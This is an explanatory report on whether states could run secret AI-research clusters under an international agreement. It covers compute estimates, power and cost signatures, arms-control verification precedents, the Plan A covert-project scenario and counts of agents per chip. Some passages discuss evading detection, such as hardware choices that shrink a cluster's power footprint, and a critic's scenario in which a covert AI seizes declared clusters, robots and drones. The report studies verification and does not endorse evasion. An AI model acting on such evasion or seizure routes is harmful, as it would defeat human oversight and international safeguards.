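# Covert Automated AI Research: How Much Hardware It Needs and Whether Hidden Clusters Can Be Found

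## Background: AI research done by AI, and the hardware it runs on

In automated AI research, AI agents do most of the work of improving AI systems. An agent here is a program built on a large language model that can carry out a task with many steps. It forms an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and reads the result. If the research succeeds, the next generation of agents does the same work better. This loop attracts companies and worries many researchers, some of whom want states to agree on limits. But a state could sign such an agreement and continue the research in secret. Whether that would work depends on how much hardware a secret effort needs before it matters and how small a facility the other parties can find.

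*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of company researchers, officials and forecasters, defines "automated AI R&D" as any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. It reserves "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. Research done mostly by agents falls between the two, and the leading companies had not yet reached that stage in late 2026.

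Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year (Soni 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Claude had some part in more than 90% of the work but ran none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

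According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff got 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. The company also declared that it had its "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In OpenAI's data, however, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

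More agent hours do not necessarily mean faster progress. IFP, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend with its newest models, while independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also disagreed, with some expecting rapid acceleration and others an early plateau. They broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible, and that much of it could happen inside a company before outsiders saw any effect. A state trying to hide such an acceleration would start from a good position if outsiders could miss it even at a company that wasn't hiding anything.

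### What the chips are for

Compute is the computing capacity of specialized AI chips, and automated research spends it in three ways.

The agents themselves need hardware, because every step an agent takes is a run of a trained model. The computing capacity used to run trained models is called inference compute. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference compute a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

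Research also needs experiment compute, which is the compute used to test ideas. To test a new training method, researchers train a model with it, usually a small one, and compare the result with the old method's. Most ideas fail, so a research program runs a great many of these trials.

Then there is the training of the next model, one long run on many chips that puts together the changes that worked.

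The best public estimates of how companies divide their compute come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving its users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A secret rival would need less than a leading company's total capacity to match its research, because it would have no customers and could do without the half that OpenAI used to serve them.

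### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of the kind that AI models perform in enormous numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP, which is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations performed per second.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on 16-bit numbers. The usual round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is the 16-bit rate.

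Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100e performs at most 10^20 FLOP/s, so it would need at least 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to do the same training. Real runs reach only part of the rated speed and take proportionally longer.

H100e measures raw computing capacity on paper. It is a rather poor guide to how many agents a cluster can run, because that also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An H100e of recent hardware therefore supports more agents than an H100e of old hardware, and a limit set in H100e would gradually allow more agents.

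### From chips to megawatts, dollars and buildings

A verifier (the state or international body that checks whether an agreement is being kept) can see buildings, power lines and purchases but not H100e, so it needs a way to convert between them.

An H100 has a rated draw of 700 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per H100e. Newer hardware needs less power for the same computing capacity. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment for 1.11 million H100e, which is 0.85 kilowatts each, or about 1.1 with a typical allowance for cooling. The Chinese hardware at the Inner Mongolia site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* needs more, with 170 megawatts of equipment for 81,000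 H100e, or about 2.7 kilowatts each with the same allowance for cooling.

Costs vary in a similar way. Epoch AI uses an average price of $25,000 for an H100 alone. Servers, networking and buildings roughly double that. Epoch AI estimated that the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion when it held some 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 per H100e. The figure for Horinger is nearly $80,000 per H100e.

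| Cluster | Power for the whole site | Chips alone, at H100 prices | Everything included | Kind of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 0.02 MW (0.02–0.04) | $0.4 million | $0.8–1.3 million | Two servers in a rack; any equipment room |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.4 MW (1.1–2.7) | $25 million | $50–80 million | One hall of an ordinary data center |
| 10,000 H100e | 14 MW (11–27) | $250 million | $500–800 million | A data center building, or a large part of one |
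| 100,000 H100e | 140 MW (110–270) | $2.5 billion | $5–8 billion | A very large building or a campus, with its own high-voltage supply |

The first power figure in each row assumes H100s, and the range runs from hardware like that in Colossus 2 to hardware like Huawei's. These rough figures are for capacity. Epoch AI finds that data centers draw on average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the 14-megawatt site would typically draw between 8 and 11 megawatts.

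The table includes the smallest size because one draft treaty would require states to register clusters above it. A machine of that size is about as noticeable as a large photocopier. At the large end of the range, the first building at Horinger to go into service holds 19,000 H100e, needs 42 megawatts for its equipment and cost an estimated $1.6 billion. The site reached 81,000 H100e with three buildings.

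These numbers fall as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, needs about 1,270 watts of chip power per H100e, compared with 700 for the H100 and about 410 for Google's TPU v6e, from 2024. Leading chips double their computation per watt every two to three years, based on trends in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A cluster of 10,000 H100e built with newer chips is therefore harder to find by its electricity use.

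By contrast, a project with a fixed budget would draw about the same power over time, because computation per dollar has improved at about the same pace as computation per watt. The power drawn by a billion dollars' worth of chips has therefore stayed roughly flat. A state that secretly spent the same sum in 2028 as in 2026 would be about as easy to detect from its power use, but would get more research done.

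### How much compute there is

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and Epoch AI reports that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, as raw capacity did in the latest yearly comparison, it would be near 50 million H100e at the end of the year, though this extrapolation could easily be off by several million. Since 2022, about 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

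Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is second with 1.02 million. New Carlisle is third, having grown to 818,000, and draws the most power of any site. Epoch AI tracks 96 sites, which together could draw 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling. That is well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

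The clusters in the table are small by comparison. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would have been 0.05% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and a cluster of 100,000 would have been 0.5%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by then, more than six times as much as the 100,000 H100e cluster.

An amount of hardware that is small next to the world total can still be powerful. According to Epoch AI, the largest site on Earth in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100e in total at the end of 2023. Most estimates of chip sales are uncertain by a factor of about two, so that amount could now go missing within the margin of error.

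### Diplomacy in December 2026

No treaty limits AI research. What exists is a set of proposals, a dialogue and some promises.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP pointed out in its assessment of the letter that "pacing" could mean many things. IFP's own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, once a company crossed one, direct resources toward safety work and putting existing AI to use. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has gone further, arguing for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development in a way that others can verify.

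The US and Chinese governments have a dialogue on AI. IFP wants the United States to use it to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare verification measures, which suggests that intergovernmental work on these issues is at an early stage.

The companies' commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, for example, has committed to slowing or stopping development of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident. It also says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. A promise between rival states differs from a company's promise to its own public because a rival will want proof.

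### Declared and undeclared data centers

Proof would involve two separate tasks. One is to check the data centers that a state has declared. The verifier knows where they are and may have inspectors or monitoring equipment inside, but must establish what the chips are doing, which can change quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models.

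The other job is to find data centers that a state has not declared. The verifier doesn't know where these sites are and can't enter them, so it must rely on imagery, electricity data, sales records and human sources. Progress on one job does little for the other, because even a perfect monitoring device is no use at a site the verifier hasn't found. IFP recommends both a fully verifiable data center, which would help with declared sites, and better means for intelligence agencies to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which would help with undeclared ones.

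An international agreement would set a declaration threshold, the cluster size above which states must register their AI chips and accept monitoring. A hidden cluster is a set of AI chips, at one or more sites, that a state was required to declare but did not. The covert project is the whole secret effort around it, including the staff, power supply, models and data. A cluster below the threshold does not count as hidden, even if its owner keeps it secret, because the agreement allows it.

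## How large a hidden research effort must be to matter

A state could break an agreement with a cluster too small to leave any other party worse off, and a verifier can safely miss a cluster like that. The smallest cluster the verifier must find depends on what the parties fear.

One concern may be that a covert project will reach a fixed dangerous capability, such as an AI system that can design a pathogen or break into well-defended networks. Whether it gets there depends on its hardware, methods and how long it has. Its rivals' progress matters only where the project can copy it.

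They may fear that the project will overtake the declared frontier, meaning the best systems the parties have built in the open. The hardware this would take depends on how fast the declared companies are advancing.

The parties may also worry that the agreement will collapse. If they discover a covert project and decide that its gains are too large to accept, they may leave. How large a project would make them leave is partly a political judgment, and it could be far smaller than the project needed to win a race.

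### How arms control drew the line

The US Senate argued over a similar problem in the 1980s. No inspection system was certain to catch every forbidden Soviet missile, so the Reagan administration adopted a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that if the Soviet Union exceeded a treaty's limits in a "militarily significant" way, the United States had to be able to detect this early enough to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

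Under Nitze's standard, whether a violation matters depends on its size and the time available to respond. The standard applies fairly well to AI, where a covert project is strategically significant if it is large enough to change the balance between the parties before the others can respond.

In practice, officials found military significance hard to assess. When the Senate approved START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, it called for a net assessment of arms control treaties based on their military significance. The physicist David Hafemeister complained that the executive branch focused on smaller issues and never did the assessment.

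Some violations did political damage out of proportion to their military effect. One example is the Krasnoyarsk radar, a case study in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (Podvig 2019). The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. In 1983 US satellites spotted one under construction deep inside Siberia. American experts disagreed about whether it would help the Soviet Union defend itself against missiles or was just an early-warning radar built where it was cheaper. The dispute damaged arms control for years, until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

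The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), the State Department found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2017 over a ground-launched cruise missile. The military gain from the violation was debatable, because Russia could lawfully have put missiles of the same range at sea. The United States still withdrew in August 2019, ending the treaty, though it had other reasons too, including China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) points out that on-site inspections had ended in 2001, which left the treaty open to violation.

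The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of less enriched uranium within a year, because less enriched uranium takes longer to turn into a weapon.

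A bomb requires a minimum mass of plutonium, but there is no equivalent number of chips, because a state with a tenth of the chips can do the same computation in ten times the time. At 40% of its rated speed, a reasonable figure for large training runs, one H100e performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. At that rate, training Grok 4 took roughly 40,000 H100e-years. A cluster of 500,000 H100e could do it in a month, and a cluster of 50,000 in about ten months.

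A limit in H100e-years would therefore fit better than a limit in chips, but it would also become outdated, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. Nor would it account for how much computing power rivals have. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb regardless of how many bombs other countries have, but 500,000 H100e could put a country ahead or hopelessly behind, depending on what its rivals have.

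### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* models such a race. The group, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, released this scenario in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*. The scenario is mainly a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They have the systems needed to carry out the agreement running by early 2030, and they develop AI slowly, reaching superintelligence in 2040. If they had kept racing, they would have reached it in 2031.

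One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100e. Smugglers had brought more than that into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has 0.25% of the world's compute, or 0.5% of what the declared companies use for research.

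The covert project seems to reach superintelligence in about 2044. A reader asked why it would need more than ten years for work that a company racing to superintelligence would finish in one, especially if the project's rivals were publishing their methods. A co-author of the plan answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

Some of the declared companies' progress leaks to the project, so it does not have to discover everything itself. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes three sets of rules for an agreement that lets research continue. Under total research transparency, which the group prefers, companies publish nearly all algorithms and code, but trained models and much of the training data stay locked in the data centers. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded perimeter alongside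 US and Chinese auditors. Redacted reports can leave the perimeter, and so can researchers, who take whatever they remember with them. Algorithmic security is stricter, since researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside.

| Rules | Algorithms and data that leak | Trained models that leak | Total progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
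| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The last column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from bigger training runs. A covert project can benefit from a bigger training run only by stealing the resulting model. Under total research transparency, the project gets half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. The supplement calls its leak estimates very rough, and the group says its members are not security experts.

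The share of progress that leaks depends heavily on the even split between algorithms and compute. Under total research transparency, 56% of all progress would leak if algorithms and data supplied 80% of it, but only 21% would leak if they supplied 20%. This is why the group wants the declared companies to improve their systems mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count and guards can watch. It accepts the leakiest rules because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects and expects outside scrutiny to improve regulation.

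To keep up, a covert project that starts level with the frontier must make up for whatever research doesn't leak from the declared companies. It must advance on its own at 62% of their pace under total research transparency, 76% under filtered transparency and 93% under algorithmic security.

The scenario's dates give a rough idea of what 500,000 H100e can produce. The declared companies take ten years to make the progress that an unrestrained race would make between early 2030 and 2031, so they move at 10% of racing pace. The covert project takes about 14 years to make the same progress. If leaks supply 38% of it, the project makes the other 62% by itself, at about 4.4% of racing pace, with 0.5% of the research compute. So a 200-fold cut in chips slows research about 23-fold, or roughly fourfold for every tenfold cut.

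A rough calculation from the scenario's outcome, much cruder than the group's own model, gives a break-even point. The project needs 6.2% of racing pace to keep up under total research transparency. If the same scaling holds, that takes about 900,000 H100e, less than twice the 500,000 the project has in the scenario. It is also less than the group's median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a well-run diversion before any detection, as quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*. The margin of safety is therefore much thinner than a comparison of 500,000 with 200 million suggests.

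One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to do so and forces the other parties to respond. This estimate combines two of the fears, so it is not the probability that a hidden project wins the race. It is also an overall judgment, and the same author thinks the likelihood of either side attempting a large covert project may be low. For comparison, a co-author gives the agreement about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years for any reason.

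A podcast summary of the plan by Rodriguez and Cox says that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but the group's own *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain. One member adds there that such projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts late, once AI systems have already automated coding, presumably because they would then have less progress left to make.

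### Three sizes of hidden cluster

The answers depend on the kind of agreement. Under a managed slowdown, such as Plan A, the declared companies continue at a limited pace. Under a full halt, the parties ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute, and the frontier stops advancing. The table extends the rough scaling above to three clusters. It assumes that each starts in 2030 with the best models available at the time, and that the slowdown includes total research transparency.

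| Hidden cluster | Share of 200 million H100e | One training run the size of Grok 4's | Superintelligence under a managed slowdown | Superintelligence under a full halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 0.0005% | 40 years | about 560 years | about 900 years |
| 50,000 H100e | 0.025% | 10 months | about 55 years | about 90 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 1 month | about 14 years | about 23 years |

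The long times are not literal predictions. They assume a constant pace, but research agents that improve themselves would speed up, and chips would wear out long before most of these projects ended. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful. A covert project reaches a fixed capability sooner under a slowdown than under a halt, because during a slowdown the declared companies keep publishing new work that it can copy.

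For overtaking the frontier, the order is reversed. Under a halt, a project passes everyone else with its first real improvement. Almost any successful project would meet that test, so the parties would need to specify how large a lead worries them.

A cluster of 1,000 H100e cannot train a large new model in a useful time, but it could run and adjust a model that the state already had when the agreement began. That could be enough if the dangerous capability is only a small step beyond the existing model. In a race against a moving frontier, the cluster would make no difference. If other parties discovered it during a managed slowdown, they would probably protest and perhaps seek an inspection. Under a halt with a limit of 16 H100e, like the one in the draft treaty mentioned earlier, the cluster would be more than 60 times the limit, and the other parties would have good reason to suspect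 that there were more.

A state with 50,000 H100e would have about half the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It could do one training run like Grok 4's each year, with little compute left for experiments. Under a managed slowdown, it would fall steadily behind because its work would advance at only about 1% of racing pace. Under a full halt, ten years of work would give it a lead equal to about six weeks of progress at racing pace.

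If a covert project gained a lead worth six weeks of progress at racing pace, the other parties could in principle erase it in six weeks, provided they found out and still had their chips. They might not still have them, because some versions of a halt would dismantle the factories that make AI chips, and the stock would then shrink as chips failed. A member of the AI 2040 team thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a real one after such a dismantling. In his example, by 2040 the covert project has cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten or a hundred and is a few years from fully automating AI research, while talks about restarting AI research openly drag on. He added that it wasn't obvious how such a case would go.

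A cluster of 500,000 H100e could do twelve training runs like Grok 4's in a year, or a few runs and many experiments. It could probably reach any capability that was one generation away in 2030. Under a managed slowdown it would still narrowly lose the race, but a project twice the size might win. Under a full halt, it would make almost as much progress in a decade as half a year of research at racing pace. Shortly before superintelligence, that much progress could turn an AI system that helps researchers into one that replaces them.

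Half a million undeclared chips would have no innocent explanation, so the other parties would be unlikely to wait to see what the project achieved. Governments would have to decide how to respond based on an estimate of where it was heading. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

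Leaving the agreement would be especially dangerous under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan pauses software progress just before it would run away, while companies build up enormous amounts of compute. If the deal collapses, that compute is available for the race the deal was meant to prevent. On this view, a covert project can do great harm even if its research makes little progress, because it can frighten the other parties into leaving.

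In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States puts its new data centers in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips there against the other for long, so each would destroy its own chips as it withdrew. How large a hidden project must be to matter would then depend partly on whether governments believed the two countries would really destroy their chips.

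### A cheap new method

All these sizes assume that progress needs a lot of compute, which some researchers doubt. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that the bottleneck to human-level AI is ideas, which people find by experimenting with small models. He expects that once someone has found the right method, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, even 1,000 H100e might be far more than a hidden effort needs to matter.

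A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* worries that a project with 1.5 million H100e could, given the right algorithm, run a huge number of human-like minds, or fewer of them much faster than real time. This assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, a common but very uncertain estimate that would give one H100e the raw capacity of one brain.

The scenario concedes part of this, saying that a new method, once discovered, would go straight to any covert projects and that no one could undo it. The plan therefore tries to make such a discovery less likely. The parties steer companies toward improvements that come from more chips, ban kinds of research they consider unsafe, and publish the rest so that no company can profit from keeping a breakthrough to itself.

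That slows discovery in the open but does much less to slow it inside a covert project, which can work on exactly the methods everyone else has agreed to avoid. Compute is again the best available answer to the reader's question about what would stop such a project, because testing a new idea at a useful scale takes hardware. But this assumes that methods of the kind Byrnes has in mind do not exist.

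Some critics would go further and restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. One such proposal requires the US and Chinese governments to both watch the laboratories. Lukas Finnveden replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and either could secretly use it. One of the plan's authors said he was open to restrictions if there were political will for them, but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

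### A frontier that stands still

The other objection applies specifically to halts. A covert project can overtake a stopped frontier more easily than a moving one, and the longer the halt lasts, the smaller the project can be. In Plan A the frontier keeps moving, largely through growth in compute that a covert project cannot match. Plan A presents this as an advantage over a halt. It also predicts better tools for finding covert projects by 2040, including reliable lie detectors.

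A critic of Plan A replied that it matters what a state can do with a clever AI. Unless the AI can build weapons from almost nothing, it needs factories, robots and a great many chips. A halted world has few of these, and other countries would notice anyone building them. Plan A's world already has them in large numbers. A covert project with a somewhat better AI could seize a few percent of the declared clusters, connect its AI to them and use the robots and drones already there.

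If the critic is right, a hidden project under a halt needs less compute to get ahead but more of everything else to benefit from its lead. A negotiator who cares about the balance of power would then tolerate a larger hidden cluster under a halt than a negotiator who cares only about who has the best AI.

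## The hardware needed to run many AI research agents

Most of a covert project's workforce would be copies of a model it already has, so a verifier needs a rough estimate of how many copies a hidden cluster can run.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chip can produce a limited number of tokens per second, and the agents running on it share them. This gives a simple formula:

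agents = H100e × (tokens per second per H100e) ÷ (tokens per second per agent)

In 2024, *Counting AGIs* made much the same calculation, dividing total compute by the compute needed to run one AI system. The middle number in the formula is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the model, the chip, the length of the text the agents work with and how fast each agent has to run.

### From operations to tokens

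A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Most large models now have many specialized parts and use only a few of them for each token, so only a small share of their parameters is active at a time. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Each token therefore takes about 98 billion operations. An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so in theory it could produce about 20,000 tokens a second.

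In practice, chips produce far fewer tokens than their rated speed would allow. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that chips running OpenAI's models reach 5 to 30% of their rated speed, which leaves 1,000 to 6,000 tokens a second.

Much of the loss comes from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips have to fetch them from memory every time they write a token, which takes the whole rack about 0.9 milliseconds. If the rack served only one agent, its arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time.

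Operators therefore serve many agents together in a batch, so that the chips fetch the parameters once for all of them. When each request has 8,000 tokens of input, the rack's total output rises until there are about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output, and extra users only slow everyone down. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, also raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

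Batching doesn't reduce the memory each agent needs for itself. The model stores intermediate results for all the text an agent has seen so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes up about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, so an agent that has accumulated 128,000 tokens of code, notes and test results needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The chips must read the agent's whole cache again for each new token.

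Longer inputs greatly reduce output. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, then estimated how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate together. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000, which is a fortieth of the first figure.

That estimate overstates the computation agents need, because it assumes each request is processed from scratch, while agents repeatedly reuse the same text. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives an example modeled on real coding sessions. In a late step, the agent took 234,900 tokens from the cache, read 1,600 new ones and wrote 390. The chips still had to process about five tokens, counting both new input and output, for every token the agent wrote.

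### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

An operator can use the same chips to run many slow agents or a few fast ones. At low speeds, trading speed for more agents barely changes the total output. In one test of GB300 chips, Forkast reports 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, and NVIDIA reports 61,400 at 30.

At higher speeds, making agents even faster greatly reduces the number a chip can run, because fast agents need small batches. In SemiAnalysis's measurements of Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, going from 64 to 141 tokens per second per user cut each chip's total output by a factor of twelve, and so cut the number of users by a factor of about 27. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates a more extreme example for a future chip. Hardware with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

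A covert project would be short of chips, and each chip does the most work when it runs slow agents. The count below therefore assumes that each agent runs at 30 tokens per second, which is near the slow end of what companies sell. The project might still need some fast agents, since many research steps have to be done in order.

### The count for four clusters

The theoretical count starts with an H100e that could produce 20,000 tokens a second running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 5 to 30% of that speed, and with five tokens processed for each one written, it can write roughly 200 to 1,200 tokens a second, which is enough for 7 to 40 agents.

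Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes AgentPerf, the best source for a measured count of how many agents a chip can run. The testers recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software, in sessions of up to 200 turns with an average of about 27,000 input tokens per request. They replay these sessions on the hardware and add agents until the responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 or more tokens per second in at least three-quarters of requests. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so it counts as one H100e. A GB300 counts as about 2.5, so the measured rates are about 23 agents per H100e on the newer GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200.

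| Cluster | Agents, from rated operations | Agents, measured on H200s | Agents, measured on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 700–4,000 | 140 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 H100e | 7,000–40,000 | 1,400 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | 70,000–400,000 | 14,000 | 230,000 |
| 100,000 H100e | 700,000–4 million | 140,000 | 2.3 million |

All the columns assume that the whole cluster runs only agents. For GB300s, the top row is the least certain, because 100 H100e is only about half a rack and the test used full racks.

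The GB300 result falls within the theoretical range and agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate for Kimi K2.6. That estimate is 6 billion tokens per second at 25,000 tokens of input, on chips that add up to about 8.5 million H100e. This works out to about 700 tokens per second per H100e, or 20 agents at 35 tokens per second each.

The H200 result is far below the range. Quilici and colleagues, who ran their own tests, attribute this to a shortage of fast memory. The chip does better with short texts. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X*, where prompts and answers are about 1,000 tokens each, an H200 supports roughly six conversations at 26 tokens per second. Tuning may explain some of the remaining gap, since NVIDIA prepared the GB300 setup for AgentPerf, while Artificial Analysis prepared the H200 setup and thinks it could be improved. H100s have less memory than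 H200s and would presumably do worse.

Even when the model and speed are fixed, the number of agents a cluster of a given size in H100e can run may vary by a factor of about 16. Power draw is no better a guide to the number of agents. On NVIDIA's figures, 23,000 agents would draw about 0.4 megawatts of chip power on GB300s and nearly 9 megawatts on H200s. A state that had to build its hidden cluster from old chips would therefore be much easier to catch than one that could get new ones.

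Larger models would lower all of these numbers. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. At 300 billion, the arithmetic alone would cut the count sixfold. Old chips can still run modest models, but they are close to useless for the largest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. It does not fit on a server of B200s, the generation after the H200. For K3, NVIDIA reports up to 80 times as much output per megawatt on GB300s as on H200s, compared with up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same test.

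Some published throughput figures count input tokens as well as output, so dividing them by the speed per user overstates how many agents a chip can serve. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* lists 82,770 tokens per second per GB300 at 103 tokens per second per user. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 800 agents per chip, but nearly all the tokens in these recorded agent sessions are old text from the cache. The median request in SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, so output was less than half a percent of the total. The chip was probably generating text for about four agents at a time.

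### Why 100,000 copies are not 100,000 researchers

An agent running around the clock, including weekends, at 30 tokens per second writes 2.6 million tokens a day. That is about 11 times the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour day, based on Epoch AI's figure of about 380 words a minute for human thought.

Agents also need more tokens than people do for the same job. Epoch AI looked at software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an agent needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do the work of an eight-hour human workday. The agent's weekly total of 18 million tokens is therefore enough for between 2 and 23 human workdays, compared with the five that a person works. Tokens per task is probably the least certain number in the calculation. *AI energy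 forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as a poorly measured variable, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

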